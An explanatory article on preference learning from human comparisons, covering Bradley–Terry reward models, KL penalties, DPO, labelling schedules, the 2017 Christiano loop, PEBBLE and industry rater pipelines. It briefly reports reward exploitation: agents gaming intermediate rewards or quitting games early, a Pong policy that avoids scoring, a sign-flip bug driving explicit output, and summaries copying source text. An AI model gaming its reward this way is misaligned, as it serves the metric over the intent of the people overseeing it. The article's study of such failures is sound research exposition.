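# Human-in-the-loop preference learning: repeated human feedback and learning from few comparisons

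## What is preference learning, and where does the human come in?

Preference learning trains a machine from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot, or reads two answers to the same question, and picks one. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to estimate what the person wants and adjusts the machine towards it. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three kinds of training that language models now go through after their initial training on text. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format from examples. Preference tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest, improves performance on problems whose answers a program can check.

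The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions or words. A *query* is a pair of behaviours that the system shows to a *rater*, who is usually a person but in many experiments is a program standing in for one. The rater's judgement of which behaviour is better is a *comparison*. A *reward model* is a second model, fitted to the comparisons, that gives any behaviour a score predicting how much raters would like it.

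### Why people compare

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error against a reward function, a formula that somebody writes in advance. The formula is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows quite what to write for a robot helping around the house. Even a slightly wrong formula can do serious damage, because the policy will learn to exploit its errors. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

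People can instead demonstrate the task, but only if they can do it themselves, and a machine that copies demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator. They can also give scores out of ten, which looks simpler still. However, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when asked for absolute numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. A score also depends on the rater's sense of what is normal, which drifts, whereas a comparison shows the rater what to judge against.

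Each comparison carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't show why the rater made that choice, so a reward model can learn to reward the wrong feature of the preferred behaviour. Raters also often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their hired labellers matched the researchers' choices 38% of the time on a positive-sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. The learning method therefore has to treat each comparison as noisy evidence.

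Training from live human judgement predates its use in language models. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework in which a person watched an agent act and pressed one key for good and another for bad. The agent modelled those signals and took the action with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and the players cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game, when rival methods cleared five or fewer, though some rivals reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Each signal still judged a single behaviour. Two groups independently introduced learning from relative judgements in 2011. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), an expert compared pairs of short runs, or trajectories, that began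 from the same situation. On a simulated car that must rock its way up a hill, 50 well-chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the machine showed one new trajectory at a time, and the expert ranked it against the best so far. A couple of dozen rankings produced a competent policy on two small simulated tasks. In both 2012 papers the "expert" was a program. Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons of short clips to deep reinforcement learning in 2017.

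### From choices to a score

Most current methods handle the noise with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every behaviour has a reward r. The probability that a rater picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time; with a gap of 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

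The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a question changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant shift for each prompt, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Answers to two different questions can therefore both score 3 without being equally good.

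To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the choices that raters actually made come out as likely as possible. For each comparison the penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

At the same gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the answer with the higher score and 1.31 if the rater picks the other one. At a gap of 2, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. If 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.67 at a gap of 2, so fitting settles near 1. Disagreement among raters is a nuisance in other respects, but here it determines how large the gap should be.

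For language, the reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of a word. For robots, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps, so the fitted model can score each moment even though the rater judges whole clips.

### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together in three steps:

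1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, typically by imitation of good written answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons.
3. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this recipe, with human-labelled comparisons, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

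The third step involves no people and is by far the largest. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million generated texts, using 5,000 human comparisons for the style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. The style tasks therefore had about 400 machine-scored texts for every human comparison.

That stretching is risky, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those the raters saw. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty when the policy strays from its starting point. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. The policy then trains on

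R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the *KL penalty*. The constant β sets its strength. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the starting model did loses 0.23 points of reward, and training keeps the change only if the reward model scores the answer highly enough to offset the loss.

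The penalty also keeps the answers varied, whereas a policy trained on reward alone might settle on one high-scoring reply. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, it also kept the text coherent, since raters judged only the style. When they used an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human raters, letting the policy drift further raised its reward but made its text less natural. The choice of β is therefore a compromise between reward and natural text. A penalty of this kind limits the harm from a faulty reward model but doesn't correct the faults.

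Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned round, this means that a policy implies a reward, namely β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

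loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen|x)/π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)] )

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. The policy does not need to generate anything during training, which makes DPO much simpler to run.

### The same 10,000 comparisons on three schedules

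The timing of the comparisons determines whether people judge the model's initial behaviour or its current behaviour. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines three schedules for collecting comparisons, and a budget of 10,000 comparisons illustrates how they differ.

**One-shot labelling**, which papers call offline RLHF, uses the whole labelling budget before the policy starts training. The starting model writes 10,000 pairs of answers, raters judge them, developers fit one reward model, and the policy trains against that fixed model. Raters never see the policy's answers after training starts, so if training changes the policy a lot, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its data. This approach is convenient because labelling and training are separate jobs, and a team can reuse published comparisons. DPO in its original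 form follows this schedule.

**Labelling in rounds**, also called periodic or iterated RLHF, splits the budget into batches, such as five rounds of 2,000 comparisons. The first round is a small version of one-shot labelling. In the second, the newly trained policy generates the pairs, and developers then fit a new reward model to all 4,000 comparisons and train a fresh copy of the starting model against it. After five rounds, raters have judged 2,000 pairs from the starting model and 8,000 from later policies, and developers have trained five reward models and five policies. Shorter rounds keep the comparisons closer to the current policy's behaviour but require more retraining. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 25,600 comparisons, each larger than the entire budget in this example.

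**Online labelling** shrinks each round to a small batch and drops the restarts. With their batch size of 64 comparisons, the budget covers 156 full batches, with 16 comparisons left over. After each batch, the algorithm slightly adjusts the reward model, then the policy, and the adjusted policy writes the next 64 pairs of answers. Every comparison is *on-policy* when the rater makes it, meaning that the answers come from the current policy and not from an earlier version or another model.

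Online labelling is difficult because raters have to keep pace with the training. Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulated rater, a large reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With that rater, an online system with several further refinements matched one-shot labelling using less than a tenth of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues, who used paid human labellers, kept at least 1,000 requests waiting at any time and refitted the reward model 19 times while the policy continued training. They called this "online", though it falls between labelling in rounds and true online labelling. The field generally uses the term loosely. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply "online RLHF" to any scheme that collects further comparisons adaptively.

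### Two meanings of "few-shot"

Collecting ten thousand comparisons takes a hired workforce, but someone teaching a robot a chore, or a chatbot their own taste, might tolerate only a few dozen questions. *Few-shot feedback* means learning a new task or a new person's preferences from a handful to about a hundred comparisons, after earlier training has taught the system most of what it needs to know. One method Kaufmann and colleagues describe is meta-learning, which uses data from earlier tasks to prepare a model to adapt quickly to a new one.

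Earlier training matters because a few answers carry little information. Thirty answers of one bit each can single out one possibility among at most about a billion. That is enough to choose among behaviours a robot already knows, but far too little to set the parameters of a large neural network from scratch. Akrour and colleagues managed with a couple of dozen rankings and no earlier training, but their policies were tiny networks with 37 and 397 parameters. What counts as "few" also depends on the field. Ziegler and colleagues considered 5,000 comparisons to be very little data.

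Papers on language models also use "few-shot" to describe a prompt that includes a few examples of the task. These examples need not be comparisons. They don't change the model's parameters, and they have no effect once the prompt is gone. The two meanings overlap when a developer puts a record of one person's past choices into the prompt, because the examples are then comparisons and the model can adapt to that person without further training.

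## How does a training loop with a person in it run, step by step?

Most later work on robots and simulated control builds on the training loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using comparisons that people kept making during training. The policies had no access to the game score or the robot tasks' built-in reward.

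### Three processes at once

1. The policy acts. The current reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a higher predicted score.
2. A selection program cuts clips of one to two seconds from that behaviour and sends pairs of them to a rater.
3. A fitting program updates the reward model on the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

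The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others. If a rater takes a break, the policy keeps training against the latest reward model, and the rater's next clips show its more recent behaviour. This is useful because simulators run much faster than people can compare clips. An Atari policy trained for 50 million steps while people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they watched at most about half a per cent of its play.

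However, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which handle such changes better. On the robot tasks, they also added a small bonus for varied actions, because a policy that has stopped exploring can't adapt when the reward model changes.

### What the rater sees and may answer

Raters could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, which trained the reward model to predict closer total rewards for the two. The system discarded "can't tell" answers, since forcing a confused rater to choose would only have added noise.

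Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which rating time grew in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation. At the chosen length, raters took 3–5 seconds on an average query.

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the player got into its situation.

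Christiano and colleagues also removed cues from the simulators that could reveal the task to the policy without any feedback from raters. Many robot simulations end the episode when the robot falls over, so the researchers removed these early endings. Atari games show the score on the screen, so they blacked it out.

### Making a usable reward from a few hundred answers

A neural network can fit a few hundred comparisons in many different ways. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled scores. The ensemble also provided a measure of uncertainty with little extra computation. The selection program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent raters the ones for which the three models' predictions varied most. To limit overfitting, the team held back about 37% of the comparisons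 from each model and tuned the model so that its loss on the held-back comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times its loss on the rest.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The plain Bradley–Terry formula makes no allowance for this, because its predicted chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

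P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Suppose the model puts A ahead by 10 and the rater picks B. Under the plain formula the loss is 10, enough for one mistake to distort the whole fit. With the correction the loss is 3.0, and it can't go higher however large the gap.

The team also normalised the predicted rewards, shifting them to an average of zero and scaling them to a fixed spread. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and its scale can drift each time the model changes, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm's settings suit rewards of a particular size. Normalising let the team keep settings that already worked for ordinary rewards.

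The labelling rate fell as training went on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy acting at random. After T steps of training, the rate was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it had halved by 2 million steps and dropped to a quarter by 6 million. Collecting many comparisons early gives the policy a decent reward model before it settles into bad behaviour. The later comparisons keep the reward model up to date as the policy reaches new situations. On Atari, the system trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that old answers wouldn't outweigh new ones.

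### How people compared with a perfect rater

Christiano and colleagues ran each task with human labels and again with a simulated rater, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, where they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

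Atari was harder: with 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved on most of the seven games but often did worse than policies trained on the real score. Human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched what the simulated rater achieved with 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested several causes, including mistakes, contractors who judged the same run differently, and uneven working hours. Because the policy kept training without waiting for people, uneven hours bunched the labels around whatever it was doing at the time. In the puzzle game Qbert, the human-trained policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

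In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the real score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns almost nothing from the score, but raters also gave credit for just getting closer. In both Ant and Enduro, people helped by rewarding partial progress, which a simulated rater that only reports the official reward can't do. These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated rater's results are averaged over three or five runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robot tasks.

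The researchers also did all the labelling for behaviours that have no official reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in under an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. An Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 queries, although changes of scenery disrupted this behaviour.

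### What happens when the labelling stops early

To see which parts of the loop mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using simulated labels throughout. Replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks made each comparison far less informative. Fitting the reward model to exact numerical scores instead of comparisons worked much worse on the robot tasks, where reward sizes vary widely, and made no consistent difference on Atari. On some tasks, random queries did better than queries chosen by disagreement.

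The most relevant test, "no online queries", collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and performance was poor. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless, identical rallies.

The simulated rater made no mistakes, so the problem was when the labels were collected. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely gets one past its opponent. Early clips therefore probably show many lost points and very few won ones, and a reward model fitted to them learns little except that missing the ball is bad. As the policy improves, it mostly encounters situations that were rare or absent in those clips. The reward model's predictions are unreliable there, but training still pushes the policy towards whatever they favour. Fresh labels fix this because they cover the situations the policy now encounters.

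The test is extreme because the early clips came from a policy that could do almost nothing. The same mechanism applies to one-shot labelling of a language model, but that model already writes well at the start, so the gap between what raters see and what the trained policy later does should be smaller.

### PEBBLE: exploring first and rescoring the past

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at US minimum wage and the computing about $25, and argued that cutting the labels much further would bring diminishing returns. Fewer labels would still help someone teaching a robot at home, who has to spend the five hours labelling themselves. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) addressed two sources of waste in the loop.

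The opening round of questions is hard to answer because a policy that acts at random mostly twitches, and a person comparing two clips of twitching has little to go on. PEBBLE therefore lets the policy explore before anyone answers a query. The policy earns a reward for novelty, calculated as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a near neighbour among the states it has already visited. Because the reward is larger in unfamiliar states, the policy learns to move in varied and fairly coherent ways. This phase takes 10,000 steps and no human time, and it keeps people from using up their answers on meaningless clips.

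Training also wasted experience. Algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour discard it after use, so they need many more steps, and a person has to supervise for longer. *Off-policy* algorithms store every step in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. However, each stored step includes its reward, which in this loop is only the reward model's estimate at the time. If the model scored a hop at 0.8 last week and scores it at −0.2 after new comparisons, the buffer holds contradictory rewards for hopping. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores everything in the buffer with the new model. This relabelling takes some computation but no new comparisons, and it makes old experience usable again. It directly reduces the number of robot steps needed, which in turn reduces the number of human answers needed, because the policy learns more between feedback sessions.

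After the exploration phase, PEBBLE alternates between feedback and training. On the walking and running tasks, a feedback session came every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the two-legged Walker had ten sessions of 140. Feedback is less continuous than in the asynchronous loop of 2017, but the rater still judges a policy that keeps changing.

PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward, using 1,400 simulated comparisons on each of three locomotion tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own reference algorithm, even with at least as many labels. Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE's parts separately on a four-legged robot. Relabelling improved performance a lot, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on the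 replay buffer.

Manipulation tasks required far more comparisons. The simulated rater's limit ranged from 2,500 comparisons for simple tasks, such as closing a drawer, to 50,000 for the hardest. At 3–5 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

The trials with real people, in which the researchers again did the rating, needed much less feedback. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 50 queries and a four-legged one learned to wave a leg from 200, and no trial took more than an hour of human time. The 2017 backflip took 900 queries, but nobody ran the two backflips side by side or scored them by a common standard. Another trial shows how human feedback can make up for a flaw in the official reward. A Walker that had learned to travel on one leg earned full marks under that reward, and Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both.

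Reusing old experience can make the rater's feedback less relevant to the current policy. PEBBLE draws its queries from the replay buffer, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the chosen clips often showed behaviour the current policy no longer produced. They instead drew queries only from the most recent behaviour, and took half of the policy's own training data from there too. With a simulated rater, the full method beat PEBBLE on all six locomotion tasks they tried. Taking even 20% of the queries from the whole history made the results worse. Stored experience therefore seems useful for training the policy but a poor source of queries.

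### Out of the simulator

PEBBLE's loop is still a standard test bed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists successors that filter out unreliable answers, explore little-visited behaviour close to the current policy, or train the reward model to give tied clips similar scores. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) used the loop to study simulated experts that answer at random or consistently backwards, with budgets of 500 to 5,000 comparisons. Simulated experts are common in this field. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone but the authors. A simulated rater also usually bases its answers on the true reward, which *SPEAR* (2026) criticises because preference learning is meant for tasks where nobody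 has that reward.

Work on physical robots has brought people back, and has had to change the loop because a real arm can't practise for millions of steps. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected labels in rounds. Raters compared pairs of complete runs on several named criteria, such as speed or hygiene. Across four tasks the arm succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 34% when people made a similar number of overall judgements. That gain comes from the separate criteria, so it isn't evidence that labelling in rounds helps.

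What raters judged changed between rounds as the arm learned to fold shorts from a total of 239 compared pairs. The early labels were mostly about whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, raters turned to wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment. They couldn't have given much useful feedback on wrinkles at the start, when there was often no fold to inspect. So as the policy improves, people see different situations and give different kinds of feedback.

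Repeated rounds can also lead a robot to behaviour that its first policy never showed. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started with an arm that lifted a cube about 10.7 cm on its way to a plate. After three rounds of 50 labelled runs, the arm lifted the cube 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Instead of using a reward model, the system trains one version of the policy on the preferred runs and another on all successful runs, then shifts the robot's movements by five times the difference between the two. The next batch contains higher lifts that a single round could not have included, and the rater can again select the highest. In the simulated version of this task, a program ranked the runs by measured height, so the result is better evidence for the value of rounds than for human judgement.

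When Rho and colleagues tested rival methods that do use a reward model, they refitted it in every round, for the reason the Pong player illustrated. They also found that the starting policy limits what feedback can achieve, because raters can only choose among the differences it produces. PEBBLE's exploration phase addresses a similar problem. In simulation, a starting policy with varied lifting heights reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. One with nearly uniform heights reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly half.

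*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the loop asynchronous, with one processor running a real arm while another trains the policy. It dropped the clips. Instead, a person watches the arm learn and takes over with a hand controller when it is about to do something wrong. Each takeover counts as a comparison in which the person's action was better than the one the policy had proposed in that situation.

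Old takeovers go out of date as the policy improves, just as stored rewards do. The system therefore keeps estimating whether the person's action is still better than what the policy would do now, and gives the comparison less weight when it no longer is. People also stepped in less often as training went on, so the labelling rate fell without a preset schedule.

Working without help, the trained arm pushed a ball to its target in 70% of attempts, against 46% for the best rival method. With a sandbag, the lead shrank to 68% against 66%. The method needs more than the takeovers. It also starts from a few expert demonstrations and uses an automatic success detector as its reward. When Mo and colleagues switched off reinforcement learning on that reward and kept only the human preferences, success at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 34%.

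## How do language-model developers collect human labels in rounds?

Someone training a robot arm can stand beside it and correct it on the spot. A language-model developer usually needs dozens of paid raters, often hired through a labelling company, and has to give them all a working model to judge. A policy that changed every few minutes would be hard to serve and harder to debug. Developers who want labels on current behaviour therefore mostly collect them in rounds:

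1. The developer freezes a snapshot of the policy and puts it online for the raters.
2. Raters give it prompts or chat with it, and choose the better of two answers.
3. The developer or the labelling company checks the work, for example by giving several raters the same pair.
4. The developer refits the reward model on old and new comparisons together, retrains the policy and freezes the result as the next snapshot.

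### Why OpenAI moved from a continuous loop to batches

In their 2019 experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues ran labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training at the same time. A schedule set how many labels the system needed at each point, and training paused if the raters fell behind. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those produced when all the labels were collected up front, but the style tasks showed no such improvement. Even so, the team planned to collect labels in batches in future.

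Software bugs caused part of the trouble, because a bug in any of the three processes broke the whole run. The researchers could often find the fault only by switching briefly to one-shot labelling. One bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards the lowest-rated text while keeping its writing fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

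Quality control was just as difficult. Scale AI, the labelling company, mixed in test questions that trusted raters had already answered. These used text from the starting model, so freelancers couldn't at first tell them from real queries. As the policy's writing changed, the test questions became recognisable. The reward model might also have already trained on a poor rater's labels by the time the company spotted the problem.

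Some raters seem to have judged summaries partly by whether they copied the source, which is quick to check. They weren't instructed to penalise copying, and the final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% from news articles. Ziegler and colleagues said that collecting labels continuously made this harder to catch.

In a follow-up project at OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to large batches. They alternated between labelling and retraining, though they called the process "offline". They fitted each reward model to all the labels collected so far, and the training set grew from about 10,800 comparisons to 41,900, then 47,100, then 64,700. They had no fixed plan for which policies to sample. Only about 23% of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning,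 and more than half involved only the two earliest supervised models and summaries written by people. Labelling in rounds therefore doesn't guarantee that most of the data are on-policy.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic began collecting labels in rounds because its reward model became unreliable at high scores. The model that supplied the first comparisons rarely wrote excellent answers, so the reward model had few examples for learning to tell a good answer from a very good one. Training then pushed the policy towards those high scores. Anthropic responded by having raters judge answers from the best available policy and adding the results to the data (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

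The team collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 used answers from the starting model. For the next 52,000, the model typically wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best to show to raters. The last 22,000 used answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the team updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. That is some 4,400 comparisons a week. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team served several snapshots of the policy at once, which also let it see which snapshot raters preferred.

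The answers improved, and choosing between them became harder. The final reward model predicted the raters' choice 74% of the time on held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. In a test with equal amounts of data, raters preferred a policy trained on a mixture of the three stages to one trained only on the first. However, the pool of raters changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, so better labels may account for some of the gain.

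### Meta's fourteen batches and six rounds

Meta collected labels on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added raters and they got faster. The batches totaled 1,418,091 comparisons, 45% of which arrived in the last three weeks. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model during the project. After each update, it showed raters answers from both the new version and the previous one, so the training labels also measured whether the model had improved.

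Meta's own reward models scored the third version above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version had a win rate above 60%. Human judges were less favorable. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time, called 31.5% of the comparisons ties, and preferred ChatGPT in the remaining 32.5%. Because the amount of data and the training algorithm changed along with the rounds, these figures measure the progress of the whole project and can't show how much the rounds themselves contributed.

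When Meta trained the third version of its model only on answers sampled from the second, the model became worse at writing poems that rhyme. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in each of Llama 3's six rounds Meta fitted the reward model to all the preference data it had, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. DPO adjusts the policy directly on the answers in each pair, and old pairs contain many answers that the current policy would no longer write. Raters could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The edited answer was then ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

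### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters limits how well any reward model can predict a single choice. Besides the projects above, *WebGPT* (2021), on a model that searches the web to answer questions, and *TaP* (2025), on automated generation of preference data, give comparable agreement figures. With two answers and no ties, guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Study | What raters compared | Agreement between raters | Agreement with researchers |
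|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 72% | 73% |
| *WebGPT* | Answers based on web searches | 73% | 74% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers to varied instructions | 73% | – |
| Bai and colleagues | Replies in open conversation | – | 63% |
| *TaP* | Answers to general instructions, ties allowed | Nearly 80% | – |

If each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs are equally hard, 73% agreement implies that p is about 0.84. So even a reward model that always identified the more popular answer would disagree with an individual rater about one time in six.

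Some pairs are harder to label than others. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained policy, the kind of pair on-policy labelling typically produces. The researchers were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, or about 95% when they discussed the summaries first.

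The figures from Ziegler and colleagues aren't comparable, because their raters chose the best of four texts. The figures are also inconsistent. An appendix gives the 38% and 46% as agreement between pairs of hired labellers, and gives 44% and 38% as agreement between the labellers and researchers.

Developers can make labels more reliable by asking several people to compare each pair. In Stiennon et al.'s study, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. But three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs, and the team usually chose to label more pairs.

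### What changes between rounds besides the model

As the language model improves, raters see more near-ties. In the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when raters called it significantly better, but 55% of the time on the near-ties.

Developers disagree about whether to keep comparisons in which the rater only slightly preferred one response. Meta kept them for Llama 2 but required a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards. For Llama 3, it discarded pairs in which raters had marked one response only slightly or marginally better. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons at the weakest level of preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than confident ones but were still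 worth including.

Developers also change the prompts over time. Meta told raters to start with fairly simple requests and move on to harder ones, then raised the difficulty again as Llama 3 improved. Harder prompts expose remaining weaknesses, but scores on successive batches then don't measure progress on a fixed test.

A few raters can produce much of the data. Five contractors produced about half the *WebGPT* data, and at one stage around 20 crowdworkers produced 80% of Anthropic's. Losing or replacing a few of them could shift the labels noticeably. Anthropic chose its regular raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, without testing whether they agreed with its researchers. OpenAI instead used a test to screen about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, then measured agreement in a separate group that had supplied no training data. Members of that group agreed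 with each other 77% of the time, so the relatively high agreement was not limited to the contractors who had supplied the training data.

Individual raters may also change their standards. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and saw the scores drift as raters adjusted to the policy's changing output. Comparisons should be less vulnerable to this drift. To check, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The share stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is evidence against a large shift across the whole pool, but the test would not detect raters drifting in opposite directions, or a change that affected only judgements of stronger policies.

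A labeller's accuracy can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, while another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The study selected these people because their accuracy drifted, so it does not show how common drift is. A decline in accuracy is also much easier to detect than a change in taste, because the images have correct labels.

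Averaging over many raters removes their errors only if the errors point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that shared stress or poor working conditions could push many raters the same way. This hypothesis has no measurements behind it yet. Testing it on existing data would be hard because preference datasets don't reliably identify the raters and usually omit how long they had been working.

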